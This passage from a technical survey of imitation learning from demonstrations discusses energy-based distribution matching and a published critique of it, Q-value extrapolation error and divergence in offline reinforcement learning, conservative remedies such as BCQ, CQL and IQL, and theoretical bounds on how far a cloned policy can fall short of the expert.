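$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_E}\big[E(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s\sim p}\big[E(\tilde s)\big],$$

where training treats the sampled states $\tilde s$ as fixed. This loss lowers the energy of the expert's states and raises the energy of states that the model itself produces.

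EDM generates these states by Langevin sampling. It starts from a random state or from one it generated earlier, and repeatedly applies

$$\tilde s\leftarrow\tilde s-\eta\,\frac{\partial E(\tilde s)}{\partial\tilde s}+\sigma\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Each sampling step moves the state towards lower energy and adds random noise. Sampling doesn't use the environment, so a sampled patient could have a combination of vital signs that no real patient would reach, or even one that is physically impossible. Each training step then computes the cloning loss on a batch of demonstrations and the difference in energy between the real and sampled states, and updates the network on the sum of the two.

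### How EDM differs from cloning

In terms of Q and V, the two losses are

$$\text{cloning: }\;-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[Q(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[V(s)],\qquad \text{EDM: }\;-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[Q(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s\sim p}[V(\tilde s)].$$

The objectives differ only in the states over which they average $V$. Jarrett and colleagues say this change partly repairs cloning, because the model's states are distributed more smoothly than those in a small dataset. They would also like to replace the expert's states in the first term, but say they can't without asking the expert what to do in the new states.

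EDM samples states outside the demonstrations, so it can train Q-values that the IQ-Learn loss does not. Suppose it samples an unvisited state $u$ where the Q-values of actions $a$ and $b$ are 0 and 5. A training step lowers each value in proportion to that action's probability, which is 0.7% for $a$ and 99.3% for $b$. The value of $b$ therefore falls much faster, and the policy in $u$ moves towards equal probabilities. This may be sensible in an unfamiliar state, but the update does not depend on what happens after taking $b$.

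With Q-values stored in a table and enough data, EDM learns the same policy as cloning. The differences between the Q-values in a state fit the expert's choices, and their overall level separately fits the logarithm of how often the expert visits that state. A high level means that the expert is often in the state, regardless of how good the state is. For example, EDM would give a traffic jam a high level if the expert were a driver who spent an hour in it.

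EDM also learns only from state-action pairs, without next states, so shuffling the pairs leaves its loss unchanged, as it does for cloning. The method uses how often states occur but not their order. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the policy and the state model are no longer connected through the dynamics, only through their shared parameters. They accept this as a drawback, but hope that learning the two tasks together will still improve the policy.

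An earlier version of the paper by Jarrett and colleagues claimed more. A conference reviewer objected that Lemma 1 was wrong because a policy's true state frequencies depend on the environment's dynamics, which are missing from the energy model. Jarrett and colleagues called the lemma "decorative and confusing" and replaced it with an introduction based on earlier energy-based models. The reviewer raised the score but still wanted some analysis of how good the approximation was. The meta-review made acceptance conditional on correcting the lemma and removing any related misleading claims. It also recommended a comparison with the simple alternative of learning a model of the environment from the recorded transitions, then matching occupancies inside that model.

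### The critique of EDM

*A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2021) raises two objections. The first is that the state model need not match the states the policy would actually visit. Adding any function $g(s)$ to all the logits in a state changes neither the policy nor its true visits, but it multiplies the state's weight in the model by $e^{g(s)}$. For example, if two states have equal probability in the model, adding $\log 9$ to the logits of one changes the split to 90% and 10%. Choosing $g(s)=-V(s)$ makes the model uniform over all states for every policy, even in an environment where each state only leads back to itself and the policy would therefore only visit the initial state.

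The two papers define the energy with opposite signs. Jarrett and colleagues use $E(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, as above, while the critique's general formula leaves out the minus sign, though its numerical example includes it. Without the minus sign, adding $\log 9$ would make a state less likely instead of more likely. The objection holds with either sign, because $g$ can be any function and $g=-V$ produces a uniform model in both cases.

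That example supports the second objection, which is that the state term can pull the learner away from the expert's policy. There are two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and one parameter $\theta$ controls both choices:

$$\pi(a_2\mid s_1)=\frac{e^\theta}{1+e^\theta},\qquad \pi(a_2\mid s_2)=\frac{e^{k\theta}}{1+e^{k\theta}},\qquad k=\tfrac12.$$

The expert has $\theta=1$, so the learner can copy it exactly. The expert takes $a_2$ about 73% of the time in $s_1$ and 62% of the time in $s_2$. At this policy, the average gradient of the cloning term is zero, as it should be. For the state term, however, the gradient for $s_2$ is

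$$\frac{\partial\log p(s_2)}{\partial\theta}\Big|_{\theta=1}=\frac{k\,e^{k}}{1+e^{k}}-\frac{e+k\,e^{k}}{2+e+e^{k}}\approx-0.245.$$

Training on $s_2$ would therefore lower $\theta$, even though the policy is already perfect. Swamy and colleagues give only the calculation for $s_2$. The gradient for $s_1$ is about +0.175, so training on $s_1$ would raise $\theta$. The two effects cancel only if the expert spends about 58% of its time in $s_1$, which is the share that the state model predicts at $\theta=1$. The environment's dynamics determine the real share, which need not match this prediction.

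The size of the error depends on how far apart they are. The table shows where the full EDM loss is lowest with unlimited demonstrations and exact sampling:

| Expert's time in $s_1$ | Learned $\theta$ | Learner takes $a_2$ in $s_1$ | Learner takes $a_2$ in $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.39 | 40% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.81 | 69% | 60% |
| 58% | 1.00 | 73% | 62% |
| 100% | 2.06 | 89% | 74% |

Cloning recovers $\theta=1$ in every row. If the expert is always in $s_2$, EDM even reverses the expert's preference and takes $a_1$ more often than $a_2$. If the expert divides its time equally, EDM's error is small and might not matter in practice.

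Jarrett and colleagues argued that the state term adds no bias because it only uses the free level of the logits. This is true in a tabular model, where the level and the policy can be set separately. In this example, a single parameter sets both, so fitting the state visits changes the policy.

Swamy and colleagues report that Jarrett and colleagues, who proposed EDM, responded with a blog post acknowledging that their notation did not separate the state model from the states the policy actually visits. Swamy and colleagues do not mention a response to the two-state example.

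A larger network would usually be freer to fit visits and choices separately, which should reduce the bias. But EDM can improve on cloning only if learning about visits changes the policy, and a network that fit the two completely separately would learn the same policy as cloning.

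## What goes wrong when learned values are used away from the demonstrations?

Demonstrations train a Q-function at the states the expert visited, but designers usually need its values elsewhere too. At deployment, the policy must act in states that no demonstration contains. During training, many methods bootstrap on actions that the learner's own policy chooses and the expert may never have taken. After training, designers may keep the Q-function as a critic (a function that judges a policy's actions) for planning, scoring behaviour or guiding further learning.

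Choosing an action depends only on how the Q-function ranks the actions within one state. Bootstrapping uses a later state's value in the training target for an earlier one, so an error can spread, even to states the expert visited. Planning and scoring compare different states, so they also depend on the overall level of the values in each state, which the demonstrations mostly do not determine.

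### How maximising selects errors

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* introduced the term "extrapolation error" for unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs that the data do not cover. The main cause is missing data. The error also arises because a small sample of next states misrepresents random transitions, and because the training loss gives most weight to pairs that are common in the data rather than pairs the learner's policy would visit.

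These errors can do harm even if they are zero on average. Suppose that ten actions in a state all have a true value of 0, and that their learned values contain independent errors from a standard normal distribution. The largest of the ten learned values is then about 1.54 on average. A learner that bootstraps on the best-looking action adds this bias, slightly discounted, to the value of the preceding pair. If the same bias recurs at every backup (every update of a value from the next one) and the discount factor is 0.99, the total approaches

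$$1.54\times(0.99+0.99^2+0.99^3+\dots)=1.54\times99\approx152.$$

The errors of a real network are not independent, so this figure only illustrates the possible scale. Soft values are less sensitive to the errors, which raise $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ by less than 0.5 on average in the same example.

At deployment, the errors make the choice of action worse, though they do not accumulate in a value. If the true value of one of the ten actions is 1 higher than that of the others, that action has the highest learned value only about 34% of the time. A wrong choice can lead to another unvisited state, where the same problem recurs. Viano and colleagues point out that value-based learners need not match the states the expert visits, so they can leave the demonstrated states even when their values look right on the data.

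### What happened on purely expert data

The clearest evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained DDPG, an algorithm whose policy learns to choose the actions its critic values most, on fixed data from a simulated one-legged robot. They tested three sources of data:

- all the transitions from a million steps of training with heavy random noise;
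- the transitions of another DDPG agent, which trained on the same data while it collected them;
- 1 million transitions from a trained expert.

The offline agent performed much worse than the agent that had collected the data in all three tests, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. On the expert data, it soon switched to actions that the expert did not take, because its critic overvalued them, and it failed to learn the task. In the second test, the offline agent did worse even though both agents learned from identical data with the same algorithm. Only the agent collecting data with its own policy could try an overvalued action and correct the estimate.

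In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found a similar failure with soft actor-critic on expert data from a simulated running robot. The returns were negative, but the learned values were very large and positive. In *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, Kumar (2019) adds that increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 samples did not help and that performance got worse as training continued. The extra data came from the same expert, so it presumably contained few of the actions whose values were wrong.

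Let $e_k(s,a)$ be the absolute error of the learned value after $k$ rounds of training, and let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the error in fitting the target in that round. Kumar and colleagues describe the accumulation as

$$e_k(s,a)\;\le\;\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Training reduces $\delta_k$ only at recorded pairs, so errors at unrecorded pairs can pass back into recorded ones, as in the successor network's targets.

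All these learners observed the true reward of every recorded transition. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the Bellman error on the data as an anchor for the values of recorded actions. In the strict setting, this error contains no observed reward. IQ-Learn, for example, can accommodate a wrong next-state value by changing the implied reward, though this incurs a larger penalty. A demonstration-only learner therefore has less information for correcting its values than the learners that failed in these experiments.

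### When the target moves with the prediction

A neural network's own updates can make the error grow, which Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) call self-excitation in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*. An update that raises the value of a recorded state-action pair also raises the value of the unrecorded pair in its target, because both values depend on the same weights. If the target rises by more than the prediction, the gap between them widens, and the next update is larger.

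Learned values can diverge even when the model has only one weight, $w$. Suppose the estimated value is $w$ for the recorded state-action pair and $2w$ for the next pair with the highest estimate, with a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. If $w=1$, the prediction is 1 and the target is 1.8. An update that raises $w$ to 1.1 also raises the target to 1.98, so the gap grows from 0.8 to 0.88. Repeated updates increase $w$ without limit, even though the correct value is 0.

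For a single transition in a network, let $x$ be the recorded pair and $x^*$ the next state with the action that the critic prefers there. Let $k(x^*,x)$ measure how strongly an update at $x$ changes the value at $x^*$. Under the analysis of Yue and colleagues, training diverges if

$$\gamma\,k(x^*,x)>k(x,x).$$

With many transitions, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix replaces this comparison, and a positive eigenvalue predicts divergence. The theory assumes that the preferred actions and the relative sizes of these influences have settled, as they did in the experiments.

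This result does not carry over directly to IQ-Learn. The example diverges because each update treats the target as fixed. If training differentiates the squared penalty through both values, the penalty in the example is proportional to $(w-1.8w)^2=0.64w^2$, and $w$ shrinks to 0. An implementation that holds the next-state value fixed during each update, as is common in reinforcement learning, can still diverge. Even with full differentiation, the values away from the data can be wrong when the implied rewards on the data are small.

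### Actions beyond the range of the data

Even if a critic is trained by bootstrapping only on recorded actions, maximising it is not necessarily safe. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines this problem for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. It separates unrecorded actions into those inside and those outside the convex hull of the recorded ones, the set of all their weighted averages. If the data at a state contain forces of 2 and 6, 4 lies inside the hull and 9 lies outside. The outputs of common networks tend to continue in a straight line beyond the data, so if the learned value is rising at 6, it may keep rising up to the largest force the robot allows.

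The researchers trained critics on four datasets, using only recorded next actions in the targets. They then trained a policy to choose the action with the highest learned value in each recorded state. The table shows the average size of the policy's actions, where the largest possible size is 1.

| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-value actions | Highest-value actions with layer normalisation |
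|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality policy | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Pen manipulation, cloned policy | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small ant maze, diverse | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Largest ant maze, diverse | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Yue and colleagues recommend layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, to prevent divergence, but it hardly changed the preference for extreme actions here. None of these datasets was purely expert, and all had rewards, but the critic's targets contained no unrecorded actions, so bootstrapping on such actions cannot explain the result. The same risk applies in principle to AVRIL, which also bootstraps only on recorded actions, if someone maximised its Q-function over a continuous range of actions.

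### Constraining or penalising unseen actions

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* proposes batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which limits the actions the learner considers. BCQ trains a generative model to propose $n$ actions similar to those in the data, adjusts each by at most $\Phi$ and chooses the one with the highest learned value. With $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, the policy resembles behavioural cloning. As $n$ and $\Phi$ grow, the method approaches ordinary Q-learning.

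BCQ also trains two critics and gives the lower estimate more weight in the target, which lowers the value of actions on which the critics disagree. If they value an action at 4 and 10 and the lower estimate gets a weight of 0.75, the combined value is 5.5. BCQ learned stable values on the expert dataset, but behavioural cloning performed best there. On data from a noisy expert, which took random actions 30% of the time, BCQ clearly outperformed both cloning and the noisy expert. BCQ could use the rewards in the data to tell the expert's good actions from the random ones.

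Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the values instead of the set of actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a penalty to the Bellman error that lowers the values of actions from some distribution $\mu$ and raises those of recorded actions:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

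Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable $\alpha$, the policy's expected learned value is a lower bound on its true value, although individual actions may still be overvalued. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range for a fixed $\alpha$. If $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ replaces the first average, the penalty is exactly the cloning loss for a softmax policy, which is why CQL resembles IQ-Learn's offline loss.

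The penalty applies at states in the dataset, so the values at unvisited states still depend on how the network generalises. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that too strong a penalty can push values far below the truth and that excessive conservatism is a difficulty even with expert data.

### Never asking about unseen actions

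Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method of *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fits a separate V-function to the values of recorded actions by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf 1[Q(s,a)<V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.5$, $V(s)$ is the ordinary average. A higher $\tau$ moves it towards the best recorded action. If two equally frequent actions have values of 0 and 10, the result is 5 for $\tau=0.5$ and 9 for $\tau=0.9$. The target for $Q(s,a)$ is then the observed reward plus $\gamma V(s')$.

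IQL learns its policy by cloning the data, weighting each recorded action by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$ so that better actions count for more. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, $V(s)$ equals $Q(s,a)$ and the weight is 1, so tabular IQL is plain behavioural cloning in that state. Rewards do not change this, because the data contain no second action there to compare.

BEAR, the method of Kumar and colleagues, allows any action that the data policy is reasonably likely to take, whatever the exact probability. If the expert is deterministic, this again leaves only one action per state. Kumar and colleagues report that BEAR matched the expert's performance on expert data and did about as well as cloning. These remedies all pull the policy towards demonstrated actions, but none adds information about unvisited states.

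### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

With rewards, there are still cases in which offline reinforcement learning can improve on cloning from expert data. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, measure how well a dataset covers the optimal policy by $C^*$, the smallest number for which

$$\mu_{\pi^*}(s,a)\le C^*\,\mu_{\mathcal D}(s,a)\quad\text{for every pair }(s,a).$$

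Here $\mu_{\pi^*}$ is the optimal policy's occupancy measure and $\mu_{\mathcal D}$ is the distribution of the data. If the two are identical, $C^*=1$. For that case, they prove that any offline learner has a worst-case loss of at least the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,H}{N},\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of recorded transitions, and no trajectory can earn more than 1. Cloning already achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Its remaining loss comes from states missing from the data, where a learner with rewards has no more information than a cloning learner.

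This changes if the starting states at deployment differ from those in the data, or if only a few states are critical. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but has to be precise when it closes its gripper. A learner with rewards can learn that many approaches are good enough, while a cloning learner tries to copy the expert's exact choices. However, the theorem for critical states assumes that the data contain every action in every state several times, which is never true of a deterministic expert's demonstrations.

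The experiments compared cloning with CQL on equal amounts of expert data. The table shows some of the results, as success rates or scores in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, medium | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| Ant maze, medium, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| Ant maze, large | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
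| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Open a door with a robot hand | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |

On the 11 expert datasets, untuned CQL beat cloning on one and tied on another. Tuned CQL beat cloning on eight, though some of the margins were smaller than the variation between runs. The tuning needed no extra rollouts. The cloning scores came from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours cloning. Rewards can therefore improve performance on expert data, but the gain depended heavily on regularising the critic.

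Noisy data helped much more. On the drawer task, CQL reached 92.4% with a noisy expert's data, which included failed attempts, while cloning reached 33.2% with the same amount of expert data. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) likewise consider offline reinforcement learning better suited to large, partly suboptimal datasets than to the small sets of successful demonstrations common in robotics.

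### Reusing the critic

Planning adds another round of maximisation, and a more thorough search leads to larger overestimates. If a planner compares ten imagined outcomes of equal true value, and their learned values contain independent standard normal errors, the highest learned value is too high by about 1.54 on average. With 1,000 outcomes, it is too high by about 3.24.

Scoring and fine-tuning require the right level of values as well as the right ranking. Dodeja and colleagues show what is missing when they build a critic from a cloned policy. They assume that the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, which gives

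$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

This splits a Q-value into a level and a policy, as before. The entropy $\mathcal H$ appears because $V$ is now the policy's ordinary expected value. The policy does not determine $V$, so Dodeja and colleagues estimate it by running the cloned policy in the environment and recording the rewards.

The method then uses the critic to compare an action from the cloned policy with one from a new policy that is still learning, and at each step the robot takes the action with the higher estimated value. If the cloned policy's values were all 10 too high, the robot would rarely try the new actions. If they were all 10 too low, it would often reject good actions from the cloned policy. With values from rollouts, the method learned precise manipulation tasks in one to two hours on a real robot. A critic trained on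 demonstrations alone could not reliably compare the two actions.

A pessimistic critic also needs adjustment before fine-tuning, as Dodeja and colleagues note for CQL. Other robotics systems train the critic on more varied data from the start. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, learns a V-function from robot rollouts, human interventions and videos of people. Such data can include failures and recoveries, which a set of successful demonstrations leaves out.

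### Signs that the values have gone wrong

Values that keep growing during training are one warning sign. For the common Adam optimiser, Yue and colleagues predict that diverging values grow roughly as the number of training steps raised to the power of the number of layers, and they observed cubic growth in a three-layer network. With plain gradient descent, they used steps 450 to 500 of one run to correctly predict a collapse at step 605. Values can also drift downwards. In their 2022 experiments, Kumar and colleagues treated extremely negative values as a sign of overfitting and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

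Without rewards, the scale of the values is harder to interpret, because their overall level can drift without changing the policy. Tracking the differences in value between actions separately is therefore useful, although these can grow without limit when the expert is deterministic.

Designers can also train several critics from different random initialisations and compare them at states away from the data. For soft Q-functions, the comparison should use $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which removes differences in level. Strong disagreement indicates that the demonstrations do not determine how the actions rank. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because networks of the same design can make the same extrapolation errors. With continuous actions, designers can also check whether the actions the critic rates highest at recorded states are shifted from the expert's towards the limits of the action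 range.

The most direct sign of trouble outside the demonstrated states is a policy that predicts held-out expert actions accurately but performs poorly in rollouts. In the earlier cliff example, the learner agrees with the expert on 99.9% of actions along the expert's trajectories, yet it loses about 10 points of return on average. Detecting this requires running the policy in the environment, so in the strict setting only the other checks are available until deployment.

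## How well can any method do from demonstrations alone?

As the cliff example showed, a learner can copy the expert almost perfectly along the expert's path and still lose many points when it acts on its own. Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how large these losses can be. Researchers later studied whether any method could avoid these losses with the same demonstrations.

### How errors compound

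Consider episodes of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a deterministic expert. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the steps of the expert's trajectories. Ross and Bagnell showed that the imitation gap is at most

$$\min\{H,\;\varepsilon H^2\}.$$

Until its first mistake, the learner visits only states that the expert would visit. The chance that it makes its first mistake at a given step is therefore at most its error rate at that step on the expert's trajectories. Over all steps, these chances add up to at most $\varepsilon H$. After the first mistake, the learner can lose at most one point per step, or $H$ points in total.

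Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, describe how the loss can reach this order. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step and never recovers from the first one. Its expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the loss is about 4.9 points over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as much. Researchers call this faster-than-linear growth compounding errors. If the learner lost only one point per mistake and then returned to the expert's path, the loss would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

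The formula takes the error rate as given, so it doesn't show how many mistakes a learner must make after seeing $N$ demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell also constructed an environment in which a learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ loses on the order of $\varepsilon H^2$. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning matches the expert there after a single trajectory, so the example shows that mistakes can cause large losses, but not that they are unavoidable.

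### A lower bound for every method

Rajaraman and colleagues supplied the missing part. For any method that learns from $N$ expert trajectories, they proved that there is an environment with $|\mathcal S|$ states and a deterministic expert for which the expected imitation gap is at least of the order of

$$\min\Big\{H,\;\frac{|\mathcal S|\,H^2}{N}\Big\}.$$

The result applies to cloning and equally to methods that infer a reward or a Q-function.

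Their environment has one bad state and $|\mathcal S|-1$ ordinary ones. In each ordinary state, one good action earns a reward of 1, and the next state is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution over the ordinary states. Every other action earns nothing and leads to the bad state, which has no exit and no rewards. The expert always takes the good action and collects the maximum total reward of $H$.

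In the proof, the good action is drawn at random, independently for each state and step. Seeing the expert act in one state therefore reveals nothing about the good action in other states, or in the same state at a different step.

One ordinary state is common. The other $|\mathcal S|-2$ are rare, and each has a probability of $1/(N+1)$ at every step. The chance that a given rare state is missing from all $N$ trajectories at a given step is

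$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N+1}\Big)^N\approx 37\%.$$

This choice makes the problem as hard as possible, because the demonstrations would almost always include a much more common state and the learner would hardly ever visit a much rarer one.

Suppose the learner now reaches a rare state that does not appear in the demonstrations at that step. The demonstrations then don't show what the expert would do there or where any of the actions lead. Inferring a reward first does not help, because the demonstrations are equally consistent with any action being the good one. With $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the learner guesses correctly with probability $1/|\mathcal A|$, and if it guesses wrong, it loses the reward for the rest of the episode.

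For 50 states, 100 steps and 50,000 trajectories, the formula gives

$$\frac{50\times100^2}{50{,}000}=10$$

points out of a possible 100. This figure omits constants, which matter here. The rare states missing at a given step have a combined probability of about 0.00035, so the learner meets at least one of them in about 3.5% of episodes. If there are two actions, it guesses wrong half the time and loses about 50 points on average when it does. Its expected loss is about 0.9 points, or nearly 1.8 if there are many actions. The constants in the published proof guarantee somewhat less, between 0.4 and 0.9.

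Letting the learner query the expert while it acts for $N$ episodes does not improve the worst case, because a learner that departs from the expert's advice ends up in the bad state and learns nothing more.

Cloning achieves the same order. Rajaraman and colleagues call a policy cloning if it repeats the expert's action wherever the data show it, whatever it does elsewhere. Such a policy can only make mistakes in states missing from the data, and the expected probability of being in one of these states is at most $4|\mathcal S|/(9N)$ at each step. By Ross and Bagnell's bound, the expected gap is then at most $4|\mathcal S|H^2/(9N)$, or about 4.4 points in the example.

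This guarantee also covers a policy derived from a Q-function if the policy repeats the recorded actions. In the tabular setting with a deterministic expert, IQ-Learn's offline loss leads to such a policy. The worst-case performance of such a method is therefore close to that of cloning.

For an expert who acts at random, cloning in a table copies the observed action frequencies. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the expected gap is at most of order $|\mathcal S|H^2\log N/N$, with no dependence on the number of actions. This bound falls much faster with $N$ than the typical error in estimating a distribution over $|\mathcal A|$ actions, which is of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal A|/N}$. The proof compares the learner with a policy that always repeats the action from the first trajectory to visit the current state. On average over possible datasets, the two have the same return. The recorded action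 is a random draw from the expert's policy, so repeating it loses no return on average until the learner reaches a state without data.

### When cloning does much better

The lower bound depends on random transitions, because a rare state can turn up at any step even if the learner has made no mistakes. If transitions are deterministic, a cloning learner that starts from a recorded initial state simply retraces the recorded trajectory. It can only go wrong if the initial state itself is new, which has a probability of order $|\mathcal S|/N$ and costs at most $H$ points. Li and colleagues cite a result by Xu and colleagues that puts the expected gap at no more than the order of

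$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,H}{N}.$$

For the same 50 states, 100 steps and 50,000 trajectories, this is 0.1 points. The guarantee requires complete trajectories, because a learner cannot retrace a path if its intermediate states are missing. The guarantee is even stronger if there are few possible initial states.

Li and colleagues stress that cloning, though optimal in the worst case, need not be the best method on every task. Suppose the expert in the lower-bound environment takes action $a$ in every state. With two actions, a learner that picks at random in unfamiliar states still loses about 0.9 points, while one that falls back on the expert's usual action loses nothing. The fallback would do badly if the expert took $b$ in the rare states and $a$ everywhere else. We cannot rank these two rules by the worst-case bound, but one may be clearly better on a particular task.

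Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that cloning is optimal for the simulated locomotion tasks common in this field. They argue that a robot that falls over resembles a learner stuck in the bad state. However, they describe the transitions in these tasks as almost deterministic, while the lower-bound environment relies on random ones. The resemblance makes large losses plausible but does not prove that cloning is optimal.

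### Log loss and the length of the task

The quadratic dependence on $H$ long seemed to be a general weakness of cloning. Foster and colleagues show that it depends on the class of policies. They assume a deterministic expert who belongs to a finite class $\Pi$ and rewards that add up to between 0 and $R$ in each episode. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy that minimises the log loss then satisfies

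$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The bound does not depend explicitly on $H$. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then $R=H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon, as long as the size of the class stays the same.

The improvement comes from counting mistakes by trajectory instead of by step. Suppose the learner is wrong in 1% of steps and an episode has 100 steps. It could make one mistake in every trajectory, or 100 mistakes in one trajectory out of 100. In an environment where the learner can't recover from a mistake, the first pattern loses far more reward. Ross and Bagnell's bound has to cover the first pattern because it uses only the average error rate per step.

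Foster and colleagues treat cloning as estimating the distribution of entire trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so maximising the likelihood of the actions also maximises the likelihood of the trajectories, even though the learner does not know the transitions. A standard result on maximum likelihood then shows that the learned trajectory distribution is close to the expert's in Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

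They then bound the imitation gap by $R$ times the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. The proof can therefore switch from the expert's states to the learner's without an extra factor of $H$.

If all policies in the class are deterministic, a simpler argument gives nearly the same bound. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\rho$ of trajectories matches all $N$ demonstrations with probability $(1-\rho)^N$. For $\rho=0.1\%$ and 50,000 trajectories, this is about $e^{-50}$, so the demonstrations almost certainly rule out all such policies unless the class contains an enormous number of them. In this case, minimising the log loss and minimising the number of wrong actions select the same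 policies, so the improvement comes entirely from the analysis. The choice of loss matters more when the expert acts at random.

The new bound is consistent with the older one because $\log|\Pi|$ can grow with $H$. The class of all policies that assign one fixed action to each state has $\log|\Pi|=|\mathcal S|\log|\mathcal A|$. If the policy can follow a different rule at every step, as the expert does in the lower-bound environment, this becomes $H|\mathcal S|\log|\mathcal A|$, and the bound is again quadratic in $H$.

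The same effect appears in the demonstrations. With one rule for all steps, the learner can pool the 50,000 trajectories of 100 steps into 5 million recorded decisions. The rare states in the proof would have to be about 100 times rarer to stay missing from the data, which divides the bound by 100. Since most practical policies, including language models, use the same network weights at every step, Foster and colleagues consider the linear case more relevant. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they found that the gap did not grow with the horizon after they normalised the rewards.

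For random experts, the worst-case bound is less favourable:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{N}}+\frac{R\log N\,\log|\Pi|}{N}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the sum, over the steps of an episode, of the expected squared difference between the value of the expert's chosen action and the value of the state. It measures how much the return depends on the expert's random choices and can be as large as $R^2$. The table gives the resulting orders of magnitude for 50 states, two actions, 100 steps and 50,000 trajectories, omitting constants and the factor $\log N$.

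| Expert | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | Order of the bound | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, one rule for all steps | 35 | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ | 0.07 |
| Deterministic, a separate rule for each step | 3,466 | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ | 6.9 |
| Random, from a class as large as in the first row | 35 | $H\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}$ | 2.6 |

Foster and colleagues prove that the square-root rate is unavoidable in general for random experts. This is consistent with the faster rate of Rajaraman and colleagues, which applies to the gap averaged over many datasets rather than the gap on a single dataset. For example, suppose an expert takes the rewarded one of two actions half the time. After 100 observations, the learner's estimate of that frequency is typically off by about 5 percentage points. It is too high as often as too low, so the average gap is zero, even though the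 gap on a single dataset usually is not.

If the expert chooses at random only between actions of equal value, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the faster rate applies again. This weakens one argument for learning values. Cloning fits how often the expert makes each arbitrary choice, but small errors in these frequencies do not worsen its performance. It still needs a policy class that can represent the frequencies, and that class may be large.

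### Experts outside the policy class

The guarantees of Foster and colleagues described so far assume realizability. A table can represent any expert whose choice depends only on the current state and step, but a neural network or a linear model may not be able to.

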